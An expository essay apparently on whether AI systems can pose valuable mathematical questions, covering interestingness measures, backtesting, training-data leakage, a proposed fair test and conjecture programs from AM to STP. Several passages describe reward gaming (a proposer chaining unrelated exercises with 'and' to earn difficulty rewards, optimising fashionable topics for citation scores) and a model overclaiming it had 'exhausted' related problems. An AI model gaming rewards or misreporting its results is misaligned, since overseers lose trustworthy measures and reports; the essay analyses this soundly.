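Suppose the collection consists of the 1,000 correct statements of the form "1 + 2 + … + n = s", with n running from 1 to 1,000, and we allow three steps to derive each one, where a step is one arithmetic operation. Addition alone gives only the first four statements, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 takes three additions. The theorem that the sum is always n(n + 1)/2 adds the other 996, since it gives every statement in three steps (add 1 to n, multiply by n, halve the result). The fact that 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 is about as long as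 the theorem, but it adds only the four statements for n from 997 to 1,000, which take at most three subtractions.

The formula rightly gives no credit for an ugly variant of a known theorem that makes nothing else easier to prove. It also prevents cheating by joining a hundred theorems with "and", since the combined statement is as long as all hundred together.

Aksenov and colleagues define related measures that a computer can calculate on Mathlib. One is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. The claims about 0 = 1 would score very high on this measure, so they also propose giving a theorem credit when other high-scoring theorems depend on it. This is much like how Google's original algorithm ranked web pages by the links to them.

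Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that the full quantity would take too much computation, and they leave practical applications of mathematics for later work. The choice of collection is a deeper problem. If it includes all provable statements up to some length, most of them will be as dull as the digits of π, and a theorem could get a huge score by making dull statements easier to prove. Giving the dull statements less weight would require deciding beforehand which statements are interesting, which is what the formula was supposed to determine.

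The formula also measures the value of an answer, which can differ greatly from the value of the question. Fermat's Last Theorem would get a modest score because few other theorems depend on it, but most of what mathematicians gained from the problem came from the theories they built while trying to solve it.

For statements that nobody has proved yet, Bengio and Whitammer suggest another heuristic, expected surprise. If the probability that a statement is true is p, its expected surprise in bits is

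H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The answer to a yes-or-no question gives 1 bit of information on average when the probability p of "yes" is 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. On this measure alone, settling the Riemann hypothesis was hardly worthwhile, because most number theorists already believed it. Asking whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd gets the highest possible score, because nobody can do better than guess.

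Rewarding progress may be better than rewarding surprise. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), an object is interesting if more computation is likely to produce a shorter description of it. A string of coin tosses is surprising but has no shorter description, so it scores close to zero. The question about π should also score low, since knowing one remote digit would hardly shorten the description of anything else. But somebody still has to estimate the progress before doing the work, and Hilbert thought this was often impossible.

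## Why question-asking is harder to test than problem-solving

Examiners can't mark an AI system's questions the way they mark its proofs, because nobody can reliably tell in advance how much a question is worth. This makes a test of question-asking harder to run and grade than a test of problem-solving. Whether an AI system is less likely to pass it is a separate issue.

How hard a task is to grade is separate from how hard it is to do. Nobody can currently check a guess about whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd, but a coin toss gets it right half the time. Splitting a 1,000-digit number into two large factors can be far beyond any computer, but checking the answer takes a single multiplication. So the difficulty of recognising good questions doesn't show that AI systems ask bad ones.

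Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a conversation he had less than a week after the Riemann proof. A fellow researcher told him that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, which was why nobody had heard of an AI coming up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The lack of a famous AI question is also weak evidence that AI can't be creative, since nearly every living mathematician would fail the same test. Mathematicians took many decades to learn how much depended on Riemann's hypothesis, so if an AI system had posed an equally good question last year, nobody would know yet.

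There is still a connection between the two senses, because developers train models on what they can grade. The usual argument that question-asking is hard both to test and to train has five premises:

- A question has no answer key.
- Its value appears late.
- A judge may recognise old questions that later became famous.
- Training needs a cheap and reliable reward.
- Any proxy for quality, such as citations or difficulty, can fail once somebody optimises it.

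### Panels and later use as an answer key

Lean can grade every answer in OEIS Open, but it can't grade the conjectures themselves. Adamczewski writes that current data don't reliably show how much mathematical interest the conjectures have received.

Experts can judge the questions instead. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026), two AI agents each wrote a conjecture that followed on from the same paper. For 12 papers, the mathematician who had written them chose the better conjecture without knowing which agent wrote which. Three AI models also compared each pair, and their majority agreed with the mathematician on 9 of the 12.

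Some of that agreement is luck. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would give. Here chance agreement is about 53%, so κ = (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.47. This suggests that such judgments aren't arbitrary, but it rests on one expert and 12 pairs. A comparison also shows only which conjecture is better, and both could be dull.

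Questions could also be graded by what mathematicians later do with them. In a New York Times interview republished by The Star, Mohammed Abouzaid said that mathematicians tend to judge a contribution by the questions it raises, and that an answer can disappoint them if it leaves nothing further to ask. But someone has to read the later papers and judge how mathematicians used the question.

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team each read the later abstracts for 90 astronomy questions and judged whether those papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it again or ignored it. They agreed on fewer than half of the questions (κ = 0.17). Two experts might have agreed more often, but Mao attributes the disagreement more to the vague categories than to the readers. Two recent AI models agreed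 with each other much more often (κ = 0.60) than either did with the people, so agreement between models is poor evidence that their labels are right.

Mathematicians should find this easier, because it is usually clearer whether a theorem settles a conjecture than whether a set of observations settles a question about a planet.

### Using the past to avoid the wait

Researchers can avoid waiting to see whether a question proves valuable by choosing a past cutoff date, such as 2020. They give a system only papers from before that date, fix its questions so that nobody can edit them, and compare them with later work. *COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) compares AI-generated theorem statements with 47,000 mathematics papers from 2024 and 2025, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with research proposals.

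One of Mao's questions shows how this can work. Before 2021, astronomers had inferred surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b. An AI-based system, using only papers from that period, asked whether the low figure was real or came from the assumptions in the analysis. Three later studies found that the analysis had produced the low figure. This looks like foresight, although the people who reworded the question before it was finalized already knew the later literature.

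Mao's later papers cover about five years, which is a short time in mathematics. Mathematicians needed 11 years to prove even part of Weil's conjectures in general. A test this short favours questions that existing tools can answer.

Originality causes a worse problem. The mathematicians of 2021 never saw the questions that a system generates today from the papers of 2020, so a question gets credit only if they thought of something like it themselves. A question that nobody else would have asked scores zero, even though it might be the best on the list.

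### Models that already know what happened

A current model's training data show which old questions became famous, so it can propose or prefer those questions without being able to judge new ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026) write in *TEMPO* that models routinely leak later knowledge into tests that use old questions, and that instructions not to use this knowledge can fail.

Choosing recent cases doesn't always help either. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), every cancer trial in the test set had reached its main completion date before Claude's training data ended. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a direct check in which five models recognised none of ten papers from after the cutoff. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that could recognise one such paper in five would still recognise none in a random sample of ten about 11% of the time.

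Mao has some evidence that memory of later papers matters less than one might fear. GPT-4.1 wrote questions as if from 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. Its training data covered what came after the first three dates, but not the last. Later papers answered about 15% of its questions for the first three dates and 16% for the last. Memory doesn't seem to have raised the rate, but most of the questions were so broad that knowing the details of later papers would hardly have helped.

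Developers can remove the later knowledge altogether by training a model only on text from before a fixed date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes three families of models trained this way. However, a model limited to the mathematics of Weil's time would have far less to learn from than today's systems, so its questions would be weak evidence about theirs.

The cleanest solution is to use new questions. On 17 August 2026, Mao fixed a set of 200 AI-generated astronomy questions, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. No current model can have been trained on those papers, but researchers must again wait years for the results. They therefore have to choose between a quick test that a model's memory of published papers may distort and a slower one that avoids this problem.

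### Why verifiable rewards favour stated problems

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a training run might make a million attempts. Computers can grade a million proofs written in Lean, but if three mathematicians each spent an hour on every one of a million research questions, the grading would take three million hours, or about 1,500 working years. Waiting to see what the field does with the questions would delay every update to the model by years.

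A developer with a fixed budget can therefore do far more training on stated problems. Existing systems that search for mathematical objects have the same focus. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that they are designed to construct explicit objects, such as counterexamples, rather than to select good problems.

The mathematicians don't have to grade every question, though, if a model can learn to imitate their judgments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations for this. The researchers train a model to predict, from the titles and abstracts of two papers, which has more citations relative to comparable work. They then use its predictions as the reward for a second model, which writes research ideas. Citations take years to accumulate, but the first model can learn from old ones and then grade new ideas within seconds.

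There seems to be a learnable pattern in which theorems mathematicians single out. Gangloff found that features known as soon as a theorem is proved help predict their choices. But some of the most useful features describe the proof, such as how many earlier results it builds on, and an open question has no proof yet. Question-asking therefore has a reward that is easy to compute, but nobody knows how far to trust it.

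### What happens when somebody optimises a proxy

Suppose an idea's citation score is the sum of its value and how fashionable its topic is. Let the two be independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for value and 3 for fashion. If an idea scores x points above average, the expected contribution of value is

x · 1/(1 + 3) = x/4.

Someone who searches a large pool and picks an idea 8 points above average should expect 2 of those points to come from value and 6 from fashion. Choosing by citations is still better than choosing at random in this example. But a model trained on the score can learn to write about fashionable topics, which raises the score without adding value. Scoring by difficulty has the same weakness, since a model could generate endless questions about remote digits of π.

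Mao's results show that a broad question can score well if the measure is simply whether later papers engage with it. Later papers are certain to relate to "How can we better understand exoplanet atmospheres?", for example. In the larger test, later papers engaged with 96% of the 125 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote from a plain prompt, but answered only 15%. They answered almost as many, 11%, of the questions that a program made by putting random papers into a template.

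A score can also reward something unrelated to quality. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that always choosing the first item scored 95.6% on a pilot benchmark of aesthetic taste. The grading instructions in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) treat similarity to an expected theorem as evidence that a conjecture is interesting. They suggest a C for many conjectures that differ from the theorem, so a model scores better by rediscovering it than by proposing something different.

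Proxies are still useful. They fail mainly when somebody optimises for them, so examiners can keep a measure out of training, change it often, or combine several that are hard to satisfy together. For example, none of those 125 questions from GPT-4.1 led later papers to overturn an accepted claim, probably because most were too vague to challenge one.

Solving problems is also a proxy. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians call it "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that maximises its number of proofs might produce thousands of theorems that teach mathematicians very little. But if the formal statement accurately captures the problem, each accepted proof at least solves it, whereas a question that scores well on a proxy may have no merit.

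### Two views of what AI will learn next

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", though they are writing about whether AI can automate AI research, not about mathematics. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This is good evidence of a gap, but one round of evaluation can't show that the gap is growing. They plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models.

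Yudkowsky seems to take the opposite view. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He thinks this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

Yet they agree on the main point, that AI improves fastest where people can check success. They disagree about which tasks those are. Yudkowsky includes AI research, while Kapoor and colleagues study much of it as an open-ended task.

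Both views allow that AI could get better at asking mathematical questions. If someone invented an accurate, easy-to-run test of a question's value, Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that progress would be rapid, and Kapoor and colleagues would have less reason to call the task open-ended. If the test were easy to run but inaccurate, models would probably get very good at passing it without asking better questions.

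### What a fair test would look like

The mathematician Bryan Birch has proposed a standard for machine discoveries. According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), two of its three conditions are that the AI makes the discovery without human intervention and that the discovery is important enough to start new research. These conditions are sensible, but they don't compare the AI with people, and most questions people ask would fail them too. A fair test could add that comparison as follows.

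On 1 January 2027, the organisers draw 200 recent papers at random, ten from each of 20 areas of mathematics. For each paper, the AI system and a specialist each write one new question of at most 300 words. The limit of one question matters because a system that could submit thousands might succeed by luck. Nobody edits the AI system's questions, and a question already in the literature scores zero.

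Before the draw, mathematicians in each area choose the human group by nominating the colleagues they think ask the best questions. These specialists get two weeks per question and the same literature as the AI system, but no help from AI. Comparing the AI system with a separate group of typical specialists would test the weaker claim that AI asks better questions than most people in the field.

To blind the test, an editor puts all 400 questions into the same format, shuffles them and publishes them without saying where they came from. Any mathematician can then work on them, so an original question has a chance to attract interest. Papers by a question's author or the author's collaborators don't count, because specialists would otherwise gain an advantage by following up their own ideas. The AI company's papers on its own system's questions don't count either.

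The organisers score the questions after five years and again after ten. They ignore papers from the first six months, since much of that work was probably under way before the questions appeared.

Under the scoring rule, a question succeeds if at least two independent groups have used its answer, or a method developed for it, to prove something else. An answer alone isn't enough, because AI systems may answer many of the questions within days. Three referees judge each question without knowing its source. They first practise on older questions, and scoring begins only if their agreement (κ) is at least 0.6.

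The number of questions needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With success rates of 10% and 20%, n is about 196, so 200 questions are just enough. Mao reached a similar figure of 209 for a different comparison, and calculated that a test with only ten questions had about a 12% chance of detecting the difference.

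Three possible results would lead to different conclusions:

| AI successes | Specialist successes | Difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 | +10 points | +3 to +17 | AI is ahead |
| 26 of 200 | 20 of 200 | +3 points | −3 to +9 | Undecided |
| 8 of 200 | 20 of 200 | −6 points | −11 to −1 | Specialists are ahead |

The result in the first row would count as superhuman question-asking relative to the best specialists. The organisers could call it robust only if they repeated it with new papers and found no broad area where the AI system was clearly behind.

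The AI system could have the higher success rate by asking many useful but modest questions, while a person asks the one that changes a field, as Weil did. So after ten years the referees should also pick the ten most important of the 400 questions. A strong claim of superiority should also require the AI system to have written at least nine of those ten, which would happen only about 1% of the time if both sides were equally good.

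Even this wouldn't show that AI was ahead of the whole field, whose researchers ask far more than 200 questions a year and gradually forget most of them.

The first result would arrive in 2032 and describe a system from 2027, which would be long out of date by then. The organisers could also ask a separate panel at the start to predict which questions will succeed. If its predictions were accurate, similar panels could assess newer systems within weeks. Developers would then want to train their models on the panels' scores, so someone would have to keep checking those scores against what mathematicians did with the questions.

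## How AI systems generate conjectures and research problems

Computer programs have proposed mathematical conjectures since the 1970s, when they could prove little. Each needs a source of candidate statements and a filter that rejects most of them.

### Rules, inequalities and formulas

Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 basic concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and spotting patterns. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with a score for how interesting it seemed, and always ran the highest-scoring one. One of its rules was to look at the inputs for which a function takes an extreme value. Once AM had a function that counts a number's divisors, this rule led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, …), and those with exactly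 three, which are the squares of primes (4, 9, 25, …). It later proposed Goldbach's conjecture.

Mathematicians already knew nearly all of this, and AM had no way to prove anything. After a while it mostly produced dull concepts. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed its early success partly to the fact that AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to such a program often gives another sensible concept. The same year, G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna complained that Lenat's descriptions of AM didn't match the program, so it is hard to tell how much of the selection Lenat did himself.

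Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston began in the 1980s, did much better. It makes conjectures about graphs, networks of points (vertices) with lines between some of them. Fajtlowicz stored a collection of graphs in the program, along with many quantities computable from a graph. Graffiti proposed inequalities between these quantities and discarded any that failed for a stored graph.

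That leaves many inequalities that are true but useless. The Dalmatian heuristic, a filter that Fajtlowicz added later, keeps a new bound only if it is tighter than all the existing ones for at least one stored graph. For example, the average distance between two vertices can't exceed the largest distance. Graffiti conjectured that it also never exceeds the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no lines between them. Four vertices in a row have distances 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, with an average of 5/3. The largest distance is 3 and the independence number is 2, so the filter would keep the conjecture. It would then reject "at most the independence number plus one", which is never the tighter bound.

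Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Many of Graffiti's other conjectures were false, and Fajtlowicz could add the counterexamples to the stored graphs so that the program wouldn't generate them again. He circulated the conjectures in a list named *Written on the Wall*, which led to dozens of papers, some by leading graph theorists. Although Fajtlowicz chose the quantities and decided what to circulate, Graffiti's fairly crude filter still found statements that specialists wanted to prove.

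The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel described in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. One of its finds is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …)))).

Both sides are about 3.784. One of the machine's algorithms computes many nested fractions like this one and looks for their values in a table of simple expressions involving the constant. It compares a few digits at first, then recomputes any matches to many more digits. Suppose it compares 15,000 fractions with 10,000 expressions, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 150 of the 150 million pairs would agree to six decimal places by luck. The probability that even one pair would agree to 30 places by luck is less than 1 in 10²¹.

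This filter removes false formulas very well, but it does not remove unimportant ones. Mathematicians soon proved many of the formulas, and some followed from known results. Yang-Hui He (2024), in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, lists them among discoveries that were already proven or had not become influential enough. The Technion team later found a structure that connects many formulas for the same constant, which is probably more valuable than any single formula.

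### When a model finds a pattern and a person states it

In 2021 researchers at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on a different method, in which a neural network helps a mathematician find a conjecture rather than writing one itself. The mathematician first suspects that one set of quantities is related to another. Researchers train the network on many examples to predict the second set from the first. If it does much better than chance, the two sets are probably related, and the researchers measure which inputs affect the prediction most. The mathematician then tries to guess a formula from those inputs.

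Marc Lackenby and András Juhász used this method on knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. The network predicted a knot's signature σ, a whole number, from measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. Three of the measurements mattered most, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope. They conjectured that

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · vol + c₂,

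where vol is the volume of the surrounding space and c₁ and c₂ are constants. This turned out to be false. They found counterexamples, added a factor for how narrow the space gets, and proved the corrected version. By the time other specialists heard about the question, it already had an answer.

The project's other result did leave a question open. Geordie Williamson was studying certain polynomials, each attached to a pair of permutations. According to a conjecture from the 1980s, the polynomial is determined by the unlabeled graph of the permutations between the two. A neural network learned to predict the polynomials from the graphs, and the edges it relied on suggested a way to split each graph into a cube-like part and a simpler part. Williamson and the DeepMind team conjectured that every such split gives the right polynomial, which would imply the older conjecture for permutations,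 and checked about three million cases. Other mathematicians took up the idea, including Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz, who used a version of it in 2023 to prove an important special case of the older conjecture.

Finding a pattern may not lead to a conjecture that people can read. Yang-Hui He cites networks that compute certain properties of geometric spaces with more than 99.9% accuracy, although nobody has extracted a formula from them. In another case, a program found a surface that separates the multiplication tables of two kinds of finite group, but it was very complicated and changed as more groups were added. These results suggest that there is something to explain, but they don't give mathematicians a statement to prove.

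There may also be no pattern that a network can learn. Yang-Hui He describes a test in which a program sees 100 consecutive terms of a sequence of zeros and ones and must predict the next. Basic methods do this perfectly when the sequence marks the multiples of 3, but none does better than chance when it records whether each whole number has an even or odd number of prime factors.

### Rewarding a model for hard statements

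A language model can write conjectures directly, without a list of quantities or a template for formulas. Developers still need to filter the conjectures, and they can use a proof checker to do it. In self-play conjecturing, a proposer writes statements and a prover tries to prove them. The proposer gets a reward for statements that are provable but hard.

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described in 2024, begins with only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory. Each round has four steps:

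1. The proposer writes a statement in a formal language, and the software blocks any symbol that would make it ungrammatical.
2. The prover searches for a proof one step at a time.
3. Minimo calculates how hard each proved statement was.
4. The model trains on the results, so the prover gets stronger and the proposer learns what the prover finds hard.

The measure of difficulty is how unlikely the prover was to choose the steps of the proof. If it gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the difficulty in bits is

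D = −log₂(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ).

A five-step proof has a difficulty of about 1.6 bits if the prover gives each step a probability of 0.8, and about 11.6 bits if it gives each step 0.2. The same statement can therefore be hard in an early round and easy in a later one, which keeps pushing the proposer toward new statements.

Minimo also learns from failed proof attempts. If the prover derives a different statement while trying to prove its target, Minimo uses that statement as a training example, as if it had been the goal. Over several rounds, the model proved conjectures that would have been much harder for its first version, and it also got better at proving human-written theorems.

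The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, works in Lean and begins with existing theorems. The proposer receives a theorem with its proof and writes a related statement. The prover makes several attempts, and Lean checks them. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed. A simple version of the proposer's reward is

R = 1 if 0 < s ≤ 1/4, and R = 0 otherwise.

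The rule excludes statements that may be false or far too difficult (s = 0) and those the prover proves too often to learn much from. STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of mostly contest-style problems, compared with about 13% for the best earlier method.

Later in 2025, other teams used similar rewards to train models on code and general reasoning. Absolute Zero uses R = 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts the solver gets right, with no reward if s is 0 or 1. This favours problems that are barely solvable. R-Zero uses R = 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, which favours problems the solver gets right half the time. A problem that the solver gets right one time in ten earns 0.9 under the first formula and 0.2 under the second.

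### Why "hard but provable" can reward pointless statements

A proposer can earn all of these rewards without writing anything a mathematician would want to know. Suppose it has a supply of routine exercises, each of which the prover gets right 70% of the time. None of them is hard enough for a reward under the rule with the limit of 1/4. But the proposer can join six unrelated exercises with "and". If the prover's successes are independent, it proves all six with probability

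0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118.

That is well below 1/4. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, so the combined statement will usually count as provable too. The proposer therefore gets its reward for statements such as "this equation has a solution, and this set has 12 elements, and this number is even …". Such a statement is true, new and hard for the prover, but nobody learns anything from it beyond what is in the six exercises.

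STP uses a filter that drops statements that are long compared with their proofs. This removes a lot of clutter, but it may miss statements that join several exercises with "and", because joining six exercises also makes the proof about six times as long. A stronger filter could split such statements and score the parts separately. The proposer might then learn to combine exercises less obviously, for example by asking for a single number that satisfies six unrelated conditions.

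STP also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the stated problems it hasn't yet proved. This is a sensible way to keep the proposer on useful topics, but people then set much of the direction by choosing the problems. Minimo has no such guide and measures a statement's value only by how hard it was to prove.

None of this is a serious fault if the aim is to train a prover, because a boring statement can still be good practice. STP's main results are scores on problems written by people. They show that self-play conjecturing can make a model better at solving stated problems, but not that mathematicians would want to work on STP's conjectures.

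### Scoring models on the questions they pose

The same idea can be used to compare models rather than train them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored eight models separately on answering questions and on posing them. They worried that people would soon be unable to write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart.

Each of the eight models wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models tried each question, giving 2,464 pairs of question and answering model. A question counted only if its author's answer survived criticism from the other models. This rule is meant to stop a model from winning with impossible or badly posed questions.

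When a model answered, the model that wrote the question could accept the answer or point to a specific error. The two models could then debate the alleged error, and the other models acted as judges. If the judges were unanimous, their verdict stood. Otherwise, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

The two scores come from a formula much like the one for ranking chess players. The probability that model b answers question i by author a successfully is

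P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_b − α_a − δ_{a,i})),

where β_b is b's strength at answering, α_a is a's strength at posing questions, and δ_{a,i} adjusts for how hard that question is compared with the author's others. If b's strength exceeds the question's total difficulty by 2, the probability is about 88%. If it falls short by 1, the probability is about 27%.

GPT-5.2 came first at posing questions and third at answering them, while DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale came first at answering and third at posing. The four strongest models were close together at answering, so their exact order there means little. The success rates on each other's questions are more informative:

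| Author of the questions | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | – | 84% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | – | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 100% | – | 98% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | – | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

GPT-5.2's questions defeated the other three leading models in 15 of 132 attempts. Questions from those three models defeated their peers in only four of 396 attempts combined. So even GPT-5.2 rarely wrote a question that its peers couldn't answer, although all four models could easily write questions that defeated GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

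The models also had to write valid questions. The four strongest did so in all 44 areas, with up to five tries each, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. Judging whether a particular alleged error was real was much easier. Even GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdict on about 93% of the 61 disputed claims that people decided.

Marro and colleagues warn that a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily better in general, and that the prompts can affect how hard the questions are. The score also depends on whether the model that wrote a question detects mistakes in the answers. A 100% success rate on GPT-4o's questions could mean that the questions were easy, that GPT-4o missed errors, or both. More importantly, each model had to be able to answer its own questions. That suits an exam, but it excludes open problems, which are the questions researchers most want.

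### 665 problems in differential geometry

In March 2026, Chen and Jiang, two mathematicians at Tongji University, tried to generate open problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. They chose 200 research directions and asked their AI system for five problems in each. The system has two parts, both running GPT-5 or GPT-5.3. A generator writes a problem and explains why it is good. An evaluator checks whether the problem is already a theorem, is at research level, makes logical sense and meets Chen and Jiang's criteria for a good problem. The generator revises the problem in response until the evaluator accepts it.

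Five problems in each of 200 directions would make 1,000, but the paper reports 665. It says that "human verification" found many of them to be unknown to experts and to have research value. It doesn't say who did the verification, how many problems they read, or how many passed, so 665 is the number of problems the system wrote, not the number found valuable. For the two problems printed in full, the evidence of novelty is that Chen and Jiang don't know of anyone who has studied them. They are specialists, so their testimony is informed, but they were judging their own system's output.

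Both printed problems are about exotic spheres. An exotic sphere can be continuously deformed into an ordinary sphere of the same dimension, but not smoothly, so calculus works differently on the two. The first problem asks whether an exotic sphere can be the "soul" of a larger space. The soul is a compact core that exists in every complete space whose curvature is never negative. (A saddle has negative curvature.) For example, the soul of an infinitely long cylinder is its circular cross-section.

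The cylinder suggests an answer to part of the problem. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found a seven-dimensional exotic sphere whose curvature is never negative. Extending it along a line, as one extends a circle to make a cylinder, gives an eight-dimensional space whose soul is the exotic sphere. So an exotic sphere can be a soul with only one extra dimension. The problem statement presents this as equivalent to its main question, but the main question also covers which exotic spheres can occur and whether the larger space can be twisted instead of a simple product, and the cylinder construction is not enough to answer those parts.

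This is a small flaw that a referee would probably catch, and what remains could become a good problem. But the generator's explanation described the problem as "deeply open", and the evaluator approved the wording despite explicit instructions to look for known answers and logical faults.

The second problem is whether one can tell an exotic sphere from an ordinary one by comparing the collections of all their possible geometries without negative curvature. It is much harder to dismiss than the first. Both problems combine well-known themes in a natural way, roughly as one would expect from a model given the literature and instructed to connect different areas. Chen and Jiang say that the system produced nothing like the Poincaré conjecture, but very few mathematicians have produced anything comparable. Chen and Jiang plan to use the problems in reinforcement learning, but they would still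 need a reward that measures a problem's value.

### The reports about OpenAI's Bel

In October 2026 a much stronger claim began to circulate, that an internal OpenAI model named Bel could find its own problems. The name had appeared in August. IT之家's *AI竞赛升温* (2026), a Chinese news item, repeated an X account's claim that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Bel, with more than ten trillion parameters. The item gives no other source.

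The claim about choosing problems comes from a mid-October essay that theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted on 23 October. According to the essay, leading AI companies are trying to show that their systems have early signs of research taste. It predicts that OpenAI "is going to say" that Bel can start from a single problem in a mathematician's area and "autonomously find and exhaust all related problems" in that person's research programme.

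This is a prediction of what a company would announce, and the quoted passage contains no problems, proofs or names of participating mathematicians. OpenAI itself says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, from 21 September, that it began training a new internal model on 28 August, and that the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI's announcement of its October release doesn't mention Bel or a model that picks its own problems. As Leech and colleagues describe, OpenAI supplied the problems for that release, so it is evidence about solving problems, not choosing them.

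The model from September may be Bel. The dates fit, since reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, but this is only a guess. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the name or the claim, and nobody has publicly shown the ability the essay describes.

AI systems can plausibly generate research problems. A mathematician who has solved a problem usually asks next whether the method works in higher dimensions, with weaker assumptions or for a related object, and a model can generate the same questions. Earlier in 2026, a Google DeepMind agent solved one of Erdős's problems and then helped to generalize the result. Doing this systematically for a whole research programme would be a major advance, but the same kind of activity.

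The claim that a model could "exhaust" the problems related to a given one would be much harder to justify, because nobody has a complete list of them. A model could report that it had solved them all when it had solved only the ones it had generated. In one fair test, the mathematician would write down the questions they planned to study and seal the list before the run. Suppose the list has 20 questions, and the model independently raises 12 of them and 300 others. It has then found 60% of the questions the mathematician considered worth asking, but those 12 make up less than 4% of its output. Someone would still have to judge whether the other 300 include better questions.

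Even complete success would cover only part of asking questions, because the mathematician would have chosen the area and the starting problem, and probably developed the definitions too. A system that works through the neighbouring problems could save a researcher years, but this would not show that it could have started the research programme.

### Whether mathematicians have taken up a question from AI

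Mathematicians have worked on questions that came partly from computer programs. Conjectures from the program Graffiti prompted dozens of papers, and DeepMind's work with Williamson led to further theorems. The clearest recent example is murmurations, a pattern in number theory that Yang-Hui He and three colleagues found in 2022.

The pattern concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1, the example used for Weil's conjectures. In the number system with p elements, where p is prime, the expected number of solutions is about p + 1. This curve has nine solutions for p = 5, three more than expected. Each curve also has a rank, the number of independent infinite families of solutions it has in fractions. Simple machine-learning programs predicted the rank surprisingly well from the solution counts for many primes.

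To find out why, the researchers examined the programs' internal weights and then averaged the solution counts over many curves of the same rank. The averages rise and fall in waves as p increases, and the shape of the waves depends on the rank. Number theorists had studied these counts for decades without noticing the waves. They soon began to look for similar waves elsewhere, and in 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for the waves in a related family of functions.

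Murmurations therefore pass two of the three conditions of the Birch test, which participants in a Cambridge workshop drew up in 2023, inspired by a talk by Birch. The test requires that the AI work without human intervention, that its statement be precise enough that a mathematician couldn't tell it from a colleague's, and that experts find the result worth pursuing. Murmurations fail the first condition because people noticed the puzzle and extracted the pattern. Yang-Hui He, who isn't a neutral judge of his own discovery, wrote in 2024 that murmurations had come closer to passing than any other AI-guided result, and that none had met all three conditions.

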